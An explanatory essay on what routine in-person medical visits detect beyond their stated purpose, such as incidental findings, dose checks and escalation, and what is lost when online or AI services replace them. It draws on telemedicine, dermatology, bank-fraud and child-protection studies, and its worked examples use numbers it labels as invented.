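# What is lost when automated services replace the routine human visit

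## What a routine visit checks besides its stated purpose

Much of ordinary medicine consists of routine visits, in which a patient sees a doctor, nurse or pharmacist for a purpose both know in advance, such as renewing a prescription. Since the late 1990s, companies and health services have moved many of these visits to online questionnaires, phone and video calls and, in 2026, to artificial intelligence (AI). The replacement usually provides what the patient came for. But the visit was also a routine checkpoint, a regular meeting with someone who could notice a problem and act on it, whatever the reason for the appointment. Whether losing this checkpoint matters depends on which problems that person used to catch and whether anyone else would have caught them.

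For example, a 68-year-old man with type 2 diabetes might visit his general practice for a six-month renewal of his ACE inhibitor, a common blood-pressure drug. The nurse feels the pulse at his wrist before putting on the cuff, because automated monitors can misread an irregular pulse. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, recommends this order. The pulse check can also reveal atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke and often causes no symptoms. Because the man has diabetes, the nurse measures his blood pressure again after he has stood for at least a minute. A drop of 20 points or more in the upper figure would be a reason to review his tablets.

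The doctor then sees that his blood tests are overdue. In its high blood pressure guideline, the American Heart Association (AHA, 2025) recommends repeating them at least once a year, partly to detect drug side effects such as disturbed sodium or potassium, and partly to find kidney disease early. When the doctor asks about new medicines, the man mentions ibuprofen from the supermarket, which can raise blood pressure and, together with an ACE inhibitor, strain the kidneys. He has also switched to a salt substitute to help his heart. NICE advises people who have diabetes or take ACE inhibitors not to use substitutes containing potassium chloride. Neither purchase appears in any medical record. He has a dry cough, which is a known side effect of his tablet and a reason to change it. He is thinner and quieter than he was in spring. As he is leaving the renewal appointment, he says that his chest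 feels tight when he walks uphill, and the doctor refers him to a heart clinic.

Late remarks of this kind are common enough to have a name, the "by the way syndrome". *Modeling the Conversation with Digital Health Assistants in Adherence Apps*, which describes the phases of a medical visit, adds that the way a doctor asks the final question can discourage patients from raising anything new.

Few visits contain all of this. Stott and Davis (1979) gave the classic account of what a visit can add in *The exceptional potential in each primary care consultation*. Besides dealing with the problem the patient brings, they wrote, a doctor can supervise continuing problems such as high blood pressure and repeat prescriptions, influence how the patient will seek help in future, and promote health or look for disease before symptoms appear. But they were describing what a visit could include, and they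 conceded that short appointments and poor organisation often prevent it. Swinglehurst, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2011), in *Receptionist input to quality and safety in repeat prescribing*, observed clinicians in four English practices when patients came in for a drug review. Most entered the code for a completed review whether or not anyone had actively discussed the drugs. A designer who assumes that visits include everything the guideline describes will therefore overstate what a new service loses, but one who considers only the appointment's stated purpose will miss most of the loss.

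### Three functions

The checks in the man's visit do three different jobs, and a service can lose one of them while keeping the others.

| In the visit | Function | What it needs | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and date of birth | Dose and eligibility check | A record to match | Receptionist |
| Pulse at the wrist | Incidental detection | Touch | Nurse or doctor |
| Pressure, seated and standing | Dose and eligibility check | A reliable cuff | Prescriber |
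| Overdue blood tests | Dose and eligibility check | Dates and results of earlier tests | Anyone can flag; prescriber decides |
| Ibuprofen, salt substitute | Dose and eligibility check | A question and a frank answer | Pharmacist or prescriber |
| Cough | Dose and eligibility check | A question, or hearing it | Prescriber |
| Weight loss, low mood | Incidental detection | Sight, and a memory of the last visit | Anyone can flag; clinician assesses |
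| Chest tightness | Incidental detection | Time, and an opening to speak | Doctor |
| Referral | Escalation | Authority to refer, and proof of arrival | Doctor and receiving clinic |

Incidental detection means finding a problem that was not the reason for the encounter. It starts with something a person happens to see, a remark, or a measurement taken for another purpose, so nobody can list in advance all the information it needs. It often requires comparing the patient's condition with how they usually are. People without a clinical licence can also notice problems. For example, a receptionist can see that a regular patient is confused and fetch a doctor.

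The dose and eligibility check confirms that the drug and dose are still right for the patient, and it is much easier to specify. The request or a calendar date triggers it. The prescriber needs the current dose, recent readings and test results, other medicines, side effects and any change in circumstances, such as pregnancy. NICE advises that women who are pregnant or planning a pregnancy should not take ACE inhibitors unless absolutely necessary. Most of this information fits on a form, but it may be hard to get. A service outside the patient's practice may have only a fill record, which lists the medicines pharmacies have dispensed to the patient but not test results or clinical notes. A prescriber could learn from the man's fill record that he collects his tablets on time, but nothing about his kidneys or the ibuprofen.

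When the person who finds a problem can't handle it, they escalate it by passing the case to someone with more skill, information or authority and making sure it arrives. They have to know how urgent the case is, who can deal with it and whether that person has received it. Swinglehurst and colleagues found that two medical practices handled this very differently. In one, doctors walked through reception several times a day, and staff had a printed alert form for doubtful requests. In the other, receptionists had no agreed route to a doctor. They stuck notes reading "OK to give?" on prescriptions awaiting signature, and the doctors were largely unaware of the checking behind each note. In safety-netting, a related method, the clinician gives the patient part of the work by saying which changes should bring them back, how soon and to whom.

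### Layers of defence

The usual way to think about such checks comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared a hazardous system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another (*Human error*, 2000). Some slices are equipment, such as alarms; others are people or procedures. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving, and a hazard reaches the patient only when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes come from active failures, the slips and mistakes of people in direct contact with the patient. Others come from what Reason called latent conditions, which can lie dormant for years. Designers and managers create these through decisions that may look sensible, such as renewing prescriptions without a visit.

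The image has its origins in engineering. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces it to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. Reactor designers call the principle defence in depth, which means using several barriers so that no single failure is enough to cause an accident.

A little arithmetic shows why a slice that rarely stops anything can still matter. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 of every 10,000 renewals carry a dangerous problem. Software alerts and the receptionist stop 95 of them before the patient sits down. The visit stops four of the remaining five, and one patient comes to harm. The doctor makes one catch in 2,500 visits, and could fairly call the visits a waste of time. Without them, five patients come to harm instead of one. In general, if *p* is the share of renewals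 with a dangerous problem, *q₁* the share of those problems that the earlier layers miss, and *q₂* the share of what is left that the visit misses, then

harm with the visit = *p* × *q₁* × *q₂*, and harm without it = *p* × *q₁*.

Removing the visit multiplies the harm by 1/*q₂*, where *q₂* is the share of problems missed by the earlier layers that the visit would also miss. Here that is a factor of five, even if the visit rarely catches anything. But if the visit has the same blind spot as the earlier layers, because the doctor reads the same outdated record, *q₂* is close to one and removing the visit adds almost no harm. The count of catches can be low in both cases, so a low count doesn't show whether the visit can be safely removed.

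The people running the service would not easily see the difference either. A practice with 500 renewals a year would go from one harmed patient every twenty years to one every four years, and nobody there could tell that from bad luck. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, made a general point about defence in depth: when several defences overlap, breaching one has no immediate visible effect, so under pressure to cut costs the defences tend to decay one after another. Rasmussen's example is the car ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different departments had each cut costs within their own field, and none could see the state of the other defences. A prescriber is in much the same position when relying on the pharmacist to spot an interaction, while the pharmacist relies on the prescriber to have examined the patient.

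Catches are rare, and many also leave no record. Reason observed that "successful outcomes rarely call attention to themselves". The best direct evidence in general practice comes from Swinglehurst and colleagues, who spent 395 hours observing staff. More than half of the repeat requests they saw receptionists process differed from the electronic list in drug, dose or date. The receptionists used their judgement to resolve the differences. Some also checked when a patient on blood-pressure tablets had last had a reading, and whether it was acceptable. In one practice, a clerk was dealing with a request for co-codamol, an opioid painkiller, from a patient whom the software had flagged for possible overuse. An administrator nearby overheard and told the clerk that the same patient had made an urgent medication request to the out-of-hours service that weekend. The letter about it had apparently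 not yet reached the record, so anyone working from the record alone would have missed it.

Doctors were often unaware of this work, and policy documents left it out, so a team that builds a replacement from the written protocol will omit it without deciding to. The study covered only four urban practices, all willing to be observed, and did not count the errors prevented. Staff also missed problems. They rarely noticed when patients stopped taking a drug, because no request arrived, and one receptionist clicked past a warning that a patient was taking too little of an antipsychotic. A later systematic review, *Impact of the clinically oriented roles of a general practice receptionist*, confirms that receptionists are pivotal to safe care and often get neither recognition nor support for it.

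Larouzee and Le Coze find Reason's model useful, but they report that critics consider it too general and its view of accidents simplistic. In practice, a designer may find it hard to decide what counts as a slice. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) surveyed 85 people, mostly from healthcare quality and policy, who said they knew the model well. Asked how to make care safer, 76 chose plugging a hole and 27 chose adding a slice. Perneger also concluded, on other experts' advice, that a health professional counts as a barrier if the role is primarily to prevent errors or harm. By that test, a doctor who renews a prescription is not a barrier, so the visit would not appear in the diagram even before anyone proposed removing it.

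### What each channel removes

A channel is the way a service is delivered: in person, by live video or phone, by questionnaire, or by AI with or without human review. The channels can be ordered by what they leave out.

Phone and video consultations take away the physical examination. They have existed for decades but became mass practice in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic made health services cut in-person visits. Ftouni, AlJardali and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges of Telemedicine during the COVID-19 pandemic*, reviewed 27 studies from the first months. The reported losses include the physical examination, blood-pressure checks and some of the non-verbal cues between patient and doctor. The review did not set out to count missed diagnoses. Patients can take some of the lost measurements at home. The American Heart Association recommends home cuff readings for adjusting treatment, combined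 with support such as counselling by telehealth, but advises against cuffless devices for managing high blood pressure.

An asynchronous visit also removes the live conversation. The patient fills in a form or sends a message, and the clinician reads it later. This practice began in the late 1990s, when websites started to supply drugs such as sildenafil (Viagra) based on an online questionnaire. Patients can answer only the questions that the designers thought of and add whatever they choose in a free-text box, so the clinician won't notice a cough that the patient doesn't mention.

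Direct-to-consumer (DTC) services, such as Hims and Ro, remove the clinician who knows the patient. Patients reach these companies directly, usually online, outside their regular source of care. A DTC doctor on a video call can see that a patient is thin but can't see that he has lost weight since his last checkup. *Direct-to-consumer telemedicine in primary care settings* (Foo, Spanos and colleagues, 2024) found 44 studies of such services published between 2019 and mid-2023. Most dealt with short-term conditions treated in isolation, and the reviewers saw a clear gap on chronic disease, which includes the high blood pressure that patients renew prescriptions for.

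The clinician is the last to be replaced. In 2026 Utah let an AI system renew certain prescriptions under a regulatory sandbox, in which a state suspends some rules so that a company can run a supervised trial.

Services did not historically remove these parts of the visit in this order, and they can remove them in any combination. The questionnaire sites of the 1990s dropped the examination, the conversation and the familiar doctor all at once, while a message to one's own practice drops only the examination and the conversation. Automated services also don't always replace a full visit. In the UK, prescriptions issued without a consultation account for three quarters of all drugs prescribed, and 4.9% of these prescriptions contain an error, according to *Protocol for using mixed methods and process improvement methodologies*, a study plan on receptionists' work. An AI renewal there would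 often replace a process involving a receptionist, a record and a signature, rather than a consultation.

For each removal, we need to establish which of the three functions survive and how we would know. One way is to send in simulated patients, who are trained actors or scripted cases with a known correct answer. Another is to measure concordance, the share of cases in which a reviewer agrees with the AI's decision. Measuring concordance costs less, but a reviewer who reads the same file as the AI cannot see the weight loss either.

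## Estimating what a visit finds by accident

A team that plans to remove a visit can estimate the loss of incidental detection if it takes one kind of problem at a time and multiplies five terms:

people helped = *N* × *u* × *l* × *r* × *b*

*N* is the number of encounters, and *u* is the share of people who have the problem without knowing it. In each encounter, *l* is the chance that someone looks or asks, and *r* is the chance that they recognise what they see. *b* is the chance that acting on the discovery helps the patient.

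It is easy to set *b* too high. A patient benefits only if finding the problem now leaves him better off than finding it later, so a finding that his optician would have made next month is worth very little. *N* also needs care, because someone who renews a prescription twice a year has the same undiscovered illness at both visits, and the second only gives the doctor another chance to find it.

Because the terms multiply, the benefit is near zero if any one of them is. For example, a doctor who never looks at patients' feet finds no foot ulcers. Moving a service online changes *l* and *r* but mostly doesn't change *u*, unless the service attracts different patients.

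### Blood pressure at 10,000 renewals

Suppose 10,000 adults each renew a prescription for eczema cream. Blood pressure is irrelevant to this prescription, so a nurse who finds that a patient's is high does so by accident.

Only *l* is based on good data here. *Use and Content of Primary Care Office-Based vs Telemedicine Care Visits* (Alexander, Tajanlangit and colleagues, 2020) reports that in the second quarter of 2020, US doctors recorded blood pressure at 69.7% of office visits but only 9.6% of telemedicine visits. The other percentages below are invented to show the method.

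| Term | In person | Online | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People renewing (*N*) | 10,000 | 10,000 | Chosen for the example |
| Have high blood pressure nobody knows about (*u*) | 5% | 5% | Illustrative |
| Someone takes a reading (*l*) | 69.7% | 9.6% | Alexander and colleagues |
| Someone recognises the problem and follows it up (*r*) | 50% | 50% | Illustrative |
| Treatment prevents a heart attack or stroke within ten years (*b*) | 2% | 2% | Illustrative |
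| People helped | 3.5 | 0.5 | Product |

Of the 500 people with undiscovered high blood pressure, about 350 get a reading if renewals are done in person, compared with 48 if they are done online. Staff follow up half of the people who get a reading, and treatment prevents a heart attack or stroke in one in fifty of those followed up. On these numbers, moving the renewals online results in three more heart attacks or strokes.

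The estimate of three is much less certain than it looks. If undiscovered high blood pressure could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, recognition from 25% to 75% and the benefit of treatment from 1% to 4%, it could be anything from 0.3 to 18. In-person visits still find about seven times as many cases as the online form whatever the invented numbers are, provided they are the same in both columns. That difference would disappear if the form obtained a reliable reading from 70% of patients, for instance with a home monitor, so a designer could remove it without knowing the other values.

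The two measured percentages also have weaknesses. They cover all primary care visits, including children's, rather than renewals specifically. They come from a few months when doctors were improvising, and the patients who still came to the office probably differed from those who stayed home.

### What drops out of a remote visit

Alexander and colleagues used a national audit in which about 4,000 doctors each quarter filled in a form for every patient they saw on two consecutive days. Telemedicine grew from 1.1% of primary care visits in 2018 and 2019 to 35.3% in the second quarter of 2020. Compared with the same quarter of the two earlier years, the number of visits with a blood-pressure reading fell by half, from 88.7 million to 44.2 million. If doctors had kept measuring blood pressure at 74.4% of visits, as before, the drop in visits alone would have reduced the number of readings by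 about 19 million. The other 25 million were lost because a smaller share of the remaining visits included a reading.

Cholesterol checks fell less, perhaps because patients usually have blood taken separately in either case. Doctors assessed cholesterol at 21.6% of office visits and 13.5% of telemedicine visits. Prescribing fell even less, with doctors ordering new medicines at 44.9% of office visits and 39.3% of telemedicine visits. So patients mostly still got the prescription, but often without the reading that used to come with it.

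The audit did not follow patients, so it can't show how many came to harm. Visits at which doctors began treating high blood pressure fell by 39%, compared with 21% for visits overall, as one would expect if doctors were finding fewer new cases. But new treatment for asthma fell by 50%, and doctors don't diagnose asthma by measuring blood pressure. The pandemic itself must account for a good part of both declines.

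Online visits can yield few blood pressure readings even when blood pressure is the reason for the visit. Doctor on Demand, a national US video service, saw 10,634 patients for high blood pressure in the first year of the pandemic. *Effective Access to Care in a Crisis Period* (Taylor, Berg and colleagues, 2021) found that only 569 of them met its criteria for analysis, which included having at least two readings. But the patients averaged about one and a half visits each, so many had little opportunity to supply a second reading.

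Clinicians decide when to take a blood pressure reading, but many other discoveries depend on the patient mentioning a second or third problem. *Comparing the content and quality of video, telephone, and face-to-face consultations* (Hammersley, Donaghy and colleagues, 2019) analysed audio recordings of 149 follow-up consultations in Scottish general practices. Patients raised an average of 2.1 problems face to face, 1.8 by phone and 1.5 by video. The difference from face to face was statistically significant for video but not for phone. Patients also volunteered about twice as much medical information in person, and clinicians gave lifestyle advice in 44% of face-to-face consultations, 24% of phone calls and 14% of video calls. Safety-netting was about equally common in all three.

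These figures don't isolate the effect of the camera, because patients chose their own channel. Those who chose to come in had consulted a median of ten times in the previous year, against five or six for the others. People with several problems may have preferred to come in person. Hammersley and colleagues acknowledge this, though they point to randomised trials of same-day appointments in which phone calls also dealt with fewer problems. Face-to-face consultations also lasted longer, at 9.6 minutes on average against under six for remote ones, so patients raised at least as many problems per minute remotely. A longer video call might recover some of the difference. The researchers had only sound, so the comparison leaves out anything a clinician noticed by looking.

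More recent work has not closed these gaps. In *Hammering nails with a screwdriver*, a 2024 study of GPs' views on video consultations, the GPs also found that these were usually shorter and often raised fewer issues, but they counted this among the benefits. A manager who measures efficiency would agree, and would therefore record lost detection as a gain. One GP said that judging a patient's general condition by video requires knowing how that patient normally is, knowledge that a direct-to-consumer doctor lacks.

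*Comparing the quality of video and phone consultations in primary care telemedicine* (2026) covered more than 180,000 appointments. Doctors judged afterward that only 13.4% of patients needed to be seen in person. This is reassuring about the problems patients called about, but not about incidental detection, because a doctor won't ask a patient to come in for a problem the doctor hasn't noticed.

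### Skin cancers outside the referral

Skin clinics offer the clearest measurements because the referral names the mark that worried the GP or the patient (the index lesion), so anything else the dermatologist finds is incidental. Aldridge, Naysmith and colleagues (2013), in *The Importance of a Full Clinical Examination*, followed 1,851 patients at clinics in Glasgow and Edinburgh, where dermatologists examined the whole skin and found 38 melanomas, a dangerous form of skin cancer. Of these, 14 were not the index lesion. In 10 of those 14 cases the index lesion was not malignant, so a dermatologist who had seen only a photograph of it might have sent the patient back to the GP without finding the melanoma.

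The Scottish finding that more than one melanoma in three was incidental does not generalise well. In *Identification of Incidental Skin Cancers Among Adults Referred to Dermatologists*, Omara, Wen and colleagues (2020) reviewed the notes of 4,726 patients who had full skin examinations in London and Oxford. Only 25 of 215 melanomas, about one in nine, were incidental. Yet the number of incidental melanomas per patient examined was not very different from the Scottish figure. The share was lower mainly because melanoma was three times as common among the index lesions. The rate per patient, rather than the share, is therefore the figure to use when estimating what a full examination adds.

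The type of cancer matters at least as much. In *Outcomes of referral to dermatology for suspicious lesions*, Viola, Tolpinrud and colleagues (2011) studied 400 US veterans and found that 61 of 149 skin cancers were incidental, but those figures include every type of skin cancer. In London and Oxford, 197 of the 242 incidental cancers were basal cell carcinomas, which can do a lot of local damage but very rarely spread.

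The best counter-evidence comes from a clinic in Cork. O'Connor, Gallagher and colleagues (2021), in *Bare necessities?*, gave 520 patients a full skin examination after the usual look at the lesion of concern, and found no extra melanoma. They had meant to allocate patients at random, but under the clinic's rules all men over 50 and everyone with a personal or family history of melanoma had the full examination, which should have made extra melanomas more likely.

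| Study | Patients examined | Cancers counted | Incidental cancers | Per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldridge and colleagues | 1,851 | Melanoma | 14 of 38 | 7.6 |
| Omara and colleagues | 4,726 | Melanoma | 25 of 215 | 5.3 |
| Omara and colleagues | 4,726 | All skin cancers | 242 of 1,117 | 51 |
| Viola and colleagues | 400 | All skin cancers | 61 of 149 | 153 |
| O’Connor and colleagues | 520 | Melanoma | 0 | 0 |

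Age is a more likely explanation for the zero than luck. The Cork patients averaged 45, about ten years younger than the Scottish ones, and the median age of the London and Oxford patients with incidental melanomas was 78. In the formula's terms, the Cork dermatologists looked just as hard, but *u* was smaller. Luck could still explain the result. At the London and Oxford rate, 520 patients would have about 2.8 incidental melanomas between them, and a clinic would find none about 6% of the time.

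The chance of finding a melanoma is even lower outside cancer clinics. *Clinical Clues to Avoid Missing Melanoma When Morphology is Not Enough* reports one melanoma for every 400 patients who have a full skin examination. At the four minutes that O'Connor and colleagues timed for each examination, that is about 27 hours of a dermatologist's work. People renewing a prescription are even less likely to have a melanoma, and clinicians don't ask them to undress. Moving a visit online therefore loses very little chance of finding a melanoma if the visit never included a skin check.

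It may lose something, though, because 90 of the 197 incidental basal cell carcinomas in London and Oxford were on the face or neck, where a GP across the desk might have seen them. Good video might show some of those too, but a questionnaire would not. Omara and colleagues recommend that skin services working from photographs see in person every patient whose index lesion looks suspicious, because these patients had more than five times as many incidental cancers as those with a harmless one. A nurse can also do the examination. In an English study covered by *Nurse‐Led Models of Service Delivery for Skin Cancer Detection*, a 2025 review, a nurse consultant who checked the whole skin found additional, unsuspected lesions in 29.1% of patients, though most such lesions are not cancers.

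### Recognising what is in front of you

Someone can look straight at a problem and miss it. Aldridge and colleagues thought that 4 of their 14 incidental melanomas had probably been in the referring doctor's field of view. The variation in *r* is easier to see at bank counters than in medicine. A cashier's job is to carry out the transaction, but the customer may be about to hand their savings to a criminal.

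In April 2025 two customers came into a British bank branch to withdraw money for a roofing company. They had already paid the company £16,000 for guttering work, and it now wanted another £15,000. The two roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. A member of staff called the police, who arrested the roofers. The call was part of the Banking Protocol, a scheme that trains branch staff to spot signs of fraud and alert local police. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, staff made 12,034 such calls in 2025, which prevented losses of £58.8 million, or about £4,900 per call, and led to 136 arrests.

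These are the banks' own figures, and nobody knows how many of the customers later paid the same criminal by phone. There are also figures for the losses that branches failed to stop. In 2020, victims of scams that trick people into making a payment themselves lost £43.6 million through branches and £96.9 million through mobile banking. In 2025, they lost £35.8 million through branches and £301.8 million through mobile banking. We can't tell from these totals whether cashiers protected people in a way the apps did not, because customers also moved their ordinary banking to their phones in those years. To compare the risk, we would need the number of genuine payments in each channel.

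The BankSafe pilot in the US gives a better comparison, because it trained the staff and kept the counter service. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, developed an online course on financial exploitation, and Virginia Tech compared employees who had taken it with a control group. The 2018 pilot involved 1,816 employees at nearly 500 branches, according to AARP. Over six months, trained employees saved customers an average of $865 each, compared with $70 for the control group, according to Virginia Tech's *Specialized bank employee training can help thwart financial exploitation of older Americans* (2019).

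A single case inflates that twelvefold difference. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* puts the trained group's total at nearly $1 million and lists one customer who avoided losing $500,000. Without that customer, the average would fall by at least half, though it would still be several times the control group's. The number of reports is a more reliable measure, and Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report* gives a reporting rate four times as high among trained staff. If a short course can do that, the value of a visit depends heavily on who is in it and what they have learned to look for. A designer who compares a new service only with an average visit may overlook the possibility of improving the visit.

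### Whether someone else would have noticed

Counting what a routine visit finds overstates its value if other people would have found the same things soon afterwards. Medical researchers rarely get to see what happens when a whole group of observers disappears at once, but child protection researchers did when schools closed in the spring of 2020.

School staff are the largest source of child-maltreatment reports in the US. *Suffering in Silence* (Baron, Goldstein and Wallace, 2020) used earlier county data from Florida to estimate how many allegations the state would normally have received in March and April 2020. The actual number was about 15,000 lower, a shortfall of 27%. The paper used data on school staffing and spending to show that school closures caused most of the shortfall. Neighbours, relatives and doctors evidently did not make up the difference, at least in those two months.

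But other things changed that spring too, and families saw less of neighbours, relatives and doctors. Benson, Fitzpatrick and Bondurant (2025), in *Beyond Reading, Writing, and Arithmetic*, avoided this problem by using 14 years of US reports and two natural comparisons. The first compares children born on either side of the birthday cut-off for starting school, who are almost the same age, though only some of them see a teacher every day. The second compares reports from just before and just after school is in session. If teachers were only reporting what someone else was about to report, the total would hardly change at either boundary. Both methods showed that educators report cases that would otherwise go unreported. A health service could get similar evidence about routine medical visits by introducing online renewals at different practices on different dates.

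The same episode shows that official counts become misleading once the observers have gone. *Child maltreatment during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a review in which thirteen studies found that maltreatment rose in the pandemic and eight found that it fell. Many of those that found a fall relied on police and child protection records, which include only reported cases. A health service that stops checking blood pressure will likewise diagnose fewer new cases of high blood pressure, and may wrongly conclude that fewer people are developing it.

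More reports are not always better, because most allegations are not proof of abuse and an investigation can itself harm a family. New York City's children's services commissioner has presented a fall in teachers' reports as an achievement, arguing that families who need childcare or counselling should get that help without a report. An opinion piece in Education Week (2025) calls the evidence behind this policy faulty and warns that too many teachers may now stay silent. We cannot tell from the commissioner's count or Florida's 15,000 missing reports how many of those reports would have helped a child.

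### The evidence from general health checks

Doctors have a similar dispute, and large trials support the sceptics. In a 2019 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, Krogsbøll and colleagues examined 17 randomised trials of general health checks. The trials compared adults from the general population who were offered screening for several diseases or risk factors at once with adults who were not. In the 11 trials that reported deaths from any cause, with about 233,000 participants, the death rate was the same in both groups (relative risk 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.03). Liss and colleagues reviewed a broader set of studies in 2021 and reached a somewhat more favourable conclusion. They found that health checks led to more diagnoses of conditions such as depression and high blood pressure and to better control of risk factors, but generally not to fewer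 deaths or heart attacks.

The trials found that health checks don't lengthen lives, but they tested only what an extra check adds to ordinary visits. People in the comparison groups could still see a GP about a sore knee and have their blood pressure taken while they were there. None of the trials tested what happens when ordinary visits stop, so we can't conclude from them that a nurse who notices something in passing achieves little. Krogsbøll and colleagues suggested that health checks may achieve little partly because GPs already test the patients they are worried about when they see them for other reasons. If so, the lack of benefit from extra checks counts in favour of the routine visit.

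That explanation is untested, and there are others. People at high risk may ignore the invitation, many of the trials began decades ago when treatments were weaker, and some of what the checks found may not have needed treatment. The trials make a very high value of *b* hard to believe, but they don't rule out a modest one. About 9% of participants died, so a relative risk of 0.97 would mean nearly 30 fewer deaths per 10,000 people, far more than the three heart attacks or strokes in the worked example.

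The trials' relevance depends on what other care a patient gets. For a healthy 35-year-old who sees a doctor several times a year, losing one renewal visit is much like going without an extra health check, which the trials suggest will matter little. The trials are almost irrelevant to a 68-year-old who sees no clinician between renewals.

Some accidental discoveries also harm patients. Overdiagnosis means correctly finding a disease that would never have troubled the patient, who is then treated unnecessarily. Aldridge and colleagues found possible evidence of this in Edinburgh. From local cancer rates, they calculated that a group matching their patients in age and sex would normally have about 0.6 invasive melanomas diagnosed in a year, but they found six incidental ones by examining each patient once. Patients at a skin cancer clinic are at higher risk than most, which explains some of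 the excess. The rest suggests that some melanomas stay on the skin for years before anyone notices them, and the researchers said it was unclear whether all of these would spread.

Finding them early may still help. *Impact of Dermatologic Screening and Methods on Breslow Thickness in Melanoma*, a 2026 study, found that melanomas detected by full-body examination averaged 0.92 mm in thickness, compared with 2.05 mm for those detected by looking at a particular lesion. Thinner melanomas have a better outlook. But the difference in thickness was not statistically significant among patients already under follow-up, so it may largely reflect who gets which examination. Thickness is also a poor guide to overdiagnosis, since a melanoma that was never going to grow will be thin whenever someone finds it.

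False alarms are a separate harm, because the patient doesn't have the disease at all. In Cork, the full examinations led to extra biopsies for 12 patients, which found one superficial basal cell carcinoma and eleven moles that were benign or only mildly abnormal. In the blood-pressure example, 9,500 of the 10,000 people do not have undiscovered high blood pressure. If one in ten of them had a high reading on the day (another invented figure), the in-person service would raise about 660 false alarms and the online service about 90. The visits that prevent three heart attacks or strokes would therefore also falsely alarm about 570 more people. That harm is small if each of them only has to repeat the reading at home for a few days, but considerable if the doctor starts tablets after a single measurement.

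## Checking the drug, the dose and the person without a visit

A prescriber can list in advance what would make a particular drug unsafe for someone, so checking the dose and the patient's eligibility should depend less on a visit than noticing problems no one was looking for. For some drugs, online services have done these checks as well as clinics, or even better. They have done worst where patients badly wanted the drug and the company couldn't find out whether their answers were true, or didn't want to.

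Each step of the check can draw on a measurement, on a record that someone else made, or on the patient's own answer.

| Step | Measurement | Record | Patient's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | Face compared with photo ID | Entry in a credit or health database | Name and date of birth, typed in |
| What they take | Drug level in blood or urine | Fill record, GP's list | Shop purchases, skipped tablets |
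| What has changed | Pregnancy test, new blood test | New diagnoses, often entered late | Side effects, plans to conceive |
| Measurements the drug requires | Cuff, scales, laboratory | Dated result | A number the patient remembers |
| Whether the dose still fits | Response to treatment | Earlier doses and dates | What the patient actually takes |
| Second look at the pharmacy | Test results sent with the prescription | The pharmacy's own history | Conversation at the counter |

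No column is best at every step. A receptionist who knows the patient's face can confirm their identity without trying, but a relative can type in the patient's name and date of birth just as easily as the patient can. The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), which regulates pharmacies in Great Britain, wants the strictness of the identity check to match the medicine. In its *Guidance for registered pharmacies providing pharmacy services at a distance* (2025), it also tells pharmacies to use software that flags one person ordering from several accounts, or several people paying with the same card. In *Consumer perceptions of direct-to-consumer electronic prescription services in Queensland, Australia*, customers in focus groups also wanted services to require identity documents and allow only one account per person.

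For prescribed drugs, a pharmacy fill record is more reliable than the patient's memory, but only the patient can say that he stopped taking the tablets in March. It is worth asking patients about side effects, because they notice a cough long before it reaches any record. Asking them about kidney function is nearly useless, because kidneys can lose much of their function without causing symptoms.

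A measurement loses much of its value if the patient is the one who passes it on. Women who use online contraception services must report a recent blood-pressure reading, according to KFF's *Contraception 2.0*, because the combined pill is riskier for women with high blood pressure. A number copied from a pharmacy's machine that morning looks the same on the form as one remembered from two years ago or made up on the spot. The service could ask for the date and a photo of the display, or lend out a cuff that sends its own readings. (Whether a drug needs the measurement at all is a separate question, which also arises with the scan before abortion pills.)

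### When patients tell the truth

Online contraception has produced the most encouraging results. Jain, Schwarz and Mehrotra (2019), in *A Study of Telecontraception*, sent the same seven simulated patients to each of nine US companies. Five of the patients had a contraindication (a condition that makes a drug unsafe or inadvisable), such as migraine with aura or having given birth 15 days earlier. The companies prescribed a contraindicated pill in only three of these five patients' 45 visits. They followed the US guidelines in 93% of visits (95% confidence interval 86% to 100%), which the researchers thought might be better than in-person clinics do.

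Patients spent an average of seven and a half minutes on each visit, and three companies required no contact with a clinician. Medical Xpress' *Secret-shopper-style study shows online birth control prescription overall safe, efficient* (2019) quotes Mehrotra's explanation that "people aren't good at checklists, but computers are very good at checklists."

Two of the three errors involved the same patient, who had a rare benign liver tumour that some forms evidently did not cover. In the third, one company gave the pill to one patient and refused another, although both reported an identical history of a blood clot in the leg. None of the companies asked whether the patient could manage to take a pill every day, an omission that the 93% does not reflect. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because it treats five scripts tried on the same nine companies as 45 separate tests.

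More importantly, every simulated patient knew about her condition and disclosed it, so the study tested whether a company acts on a true answer. None of the seven had undiagnosed high blood pressure, which a woman can't disclose because she doesn't know she has it.

Online prescribing of erectile-dysfunction drugs also compares well with clinics. Utah signed a contract with an internet prescribing service for these drugs in 2002 (Medical Xpress, *Researchers examine safety of Internet prescriber service providing erectile dysfunction medications*, 2008). In *Safety of Prescribing PDE-5 Inhibitors via e-Medicine vs Traditional Medicine* (2008), Munger, Stoddard and colleagues compared the records of 500 online clients with those of 500 clinic patients. They looked for prescriptions that clashed with another drug or with serious heart disease, and checked whether the prescriber had asked the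 standard diagnostic questions and explained how to use the drug. The online service was no worse than the clinics on any of six safety measures. It was better at giving advice, as every online client received written product information, while the clinics had recorded no instructions for 51.8% of their patients (Urology Times, *Online prescribing of ED meds*, 2008).

The online clients were easier to treat safely because, on average, they were ten years younger than the clinic patients and took 0.4 medicines, compared with 5.1. Munger and colleagues corrected for such differences statistically, but it is hard to make such different groups comparable.

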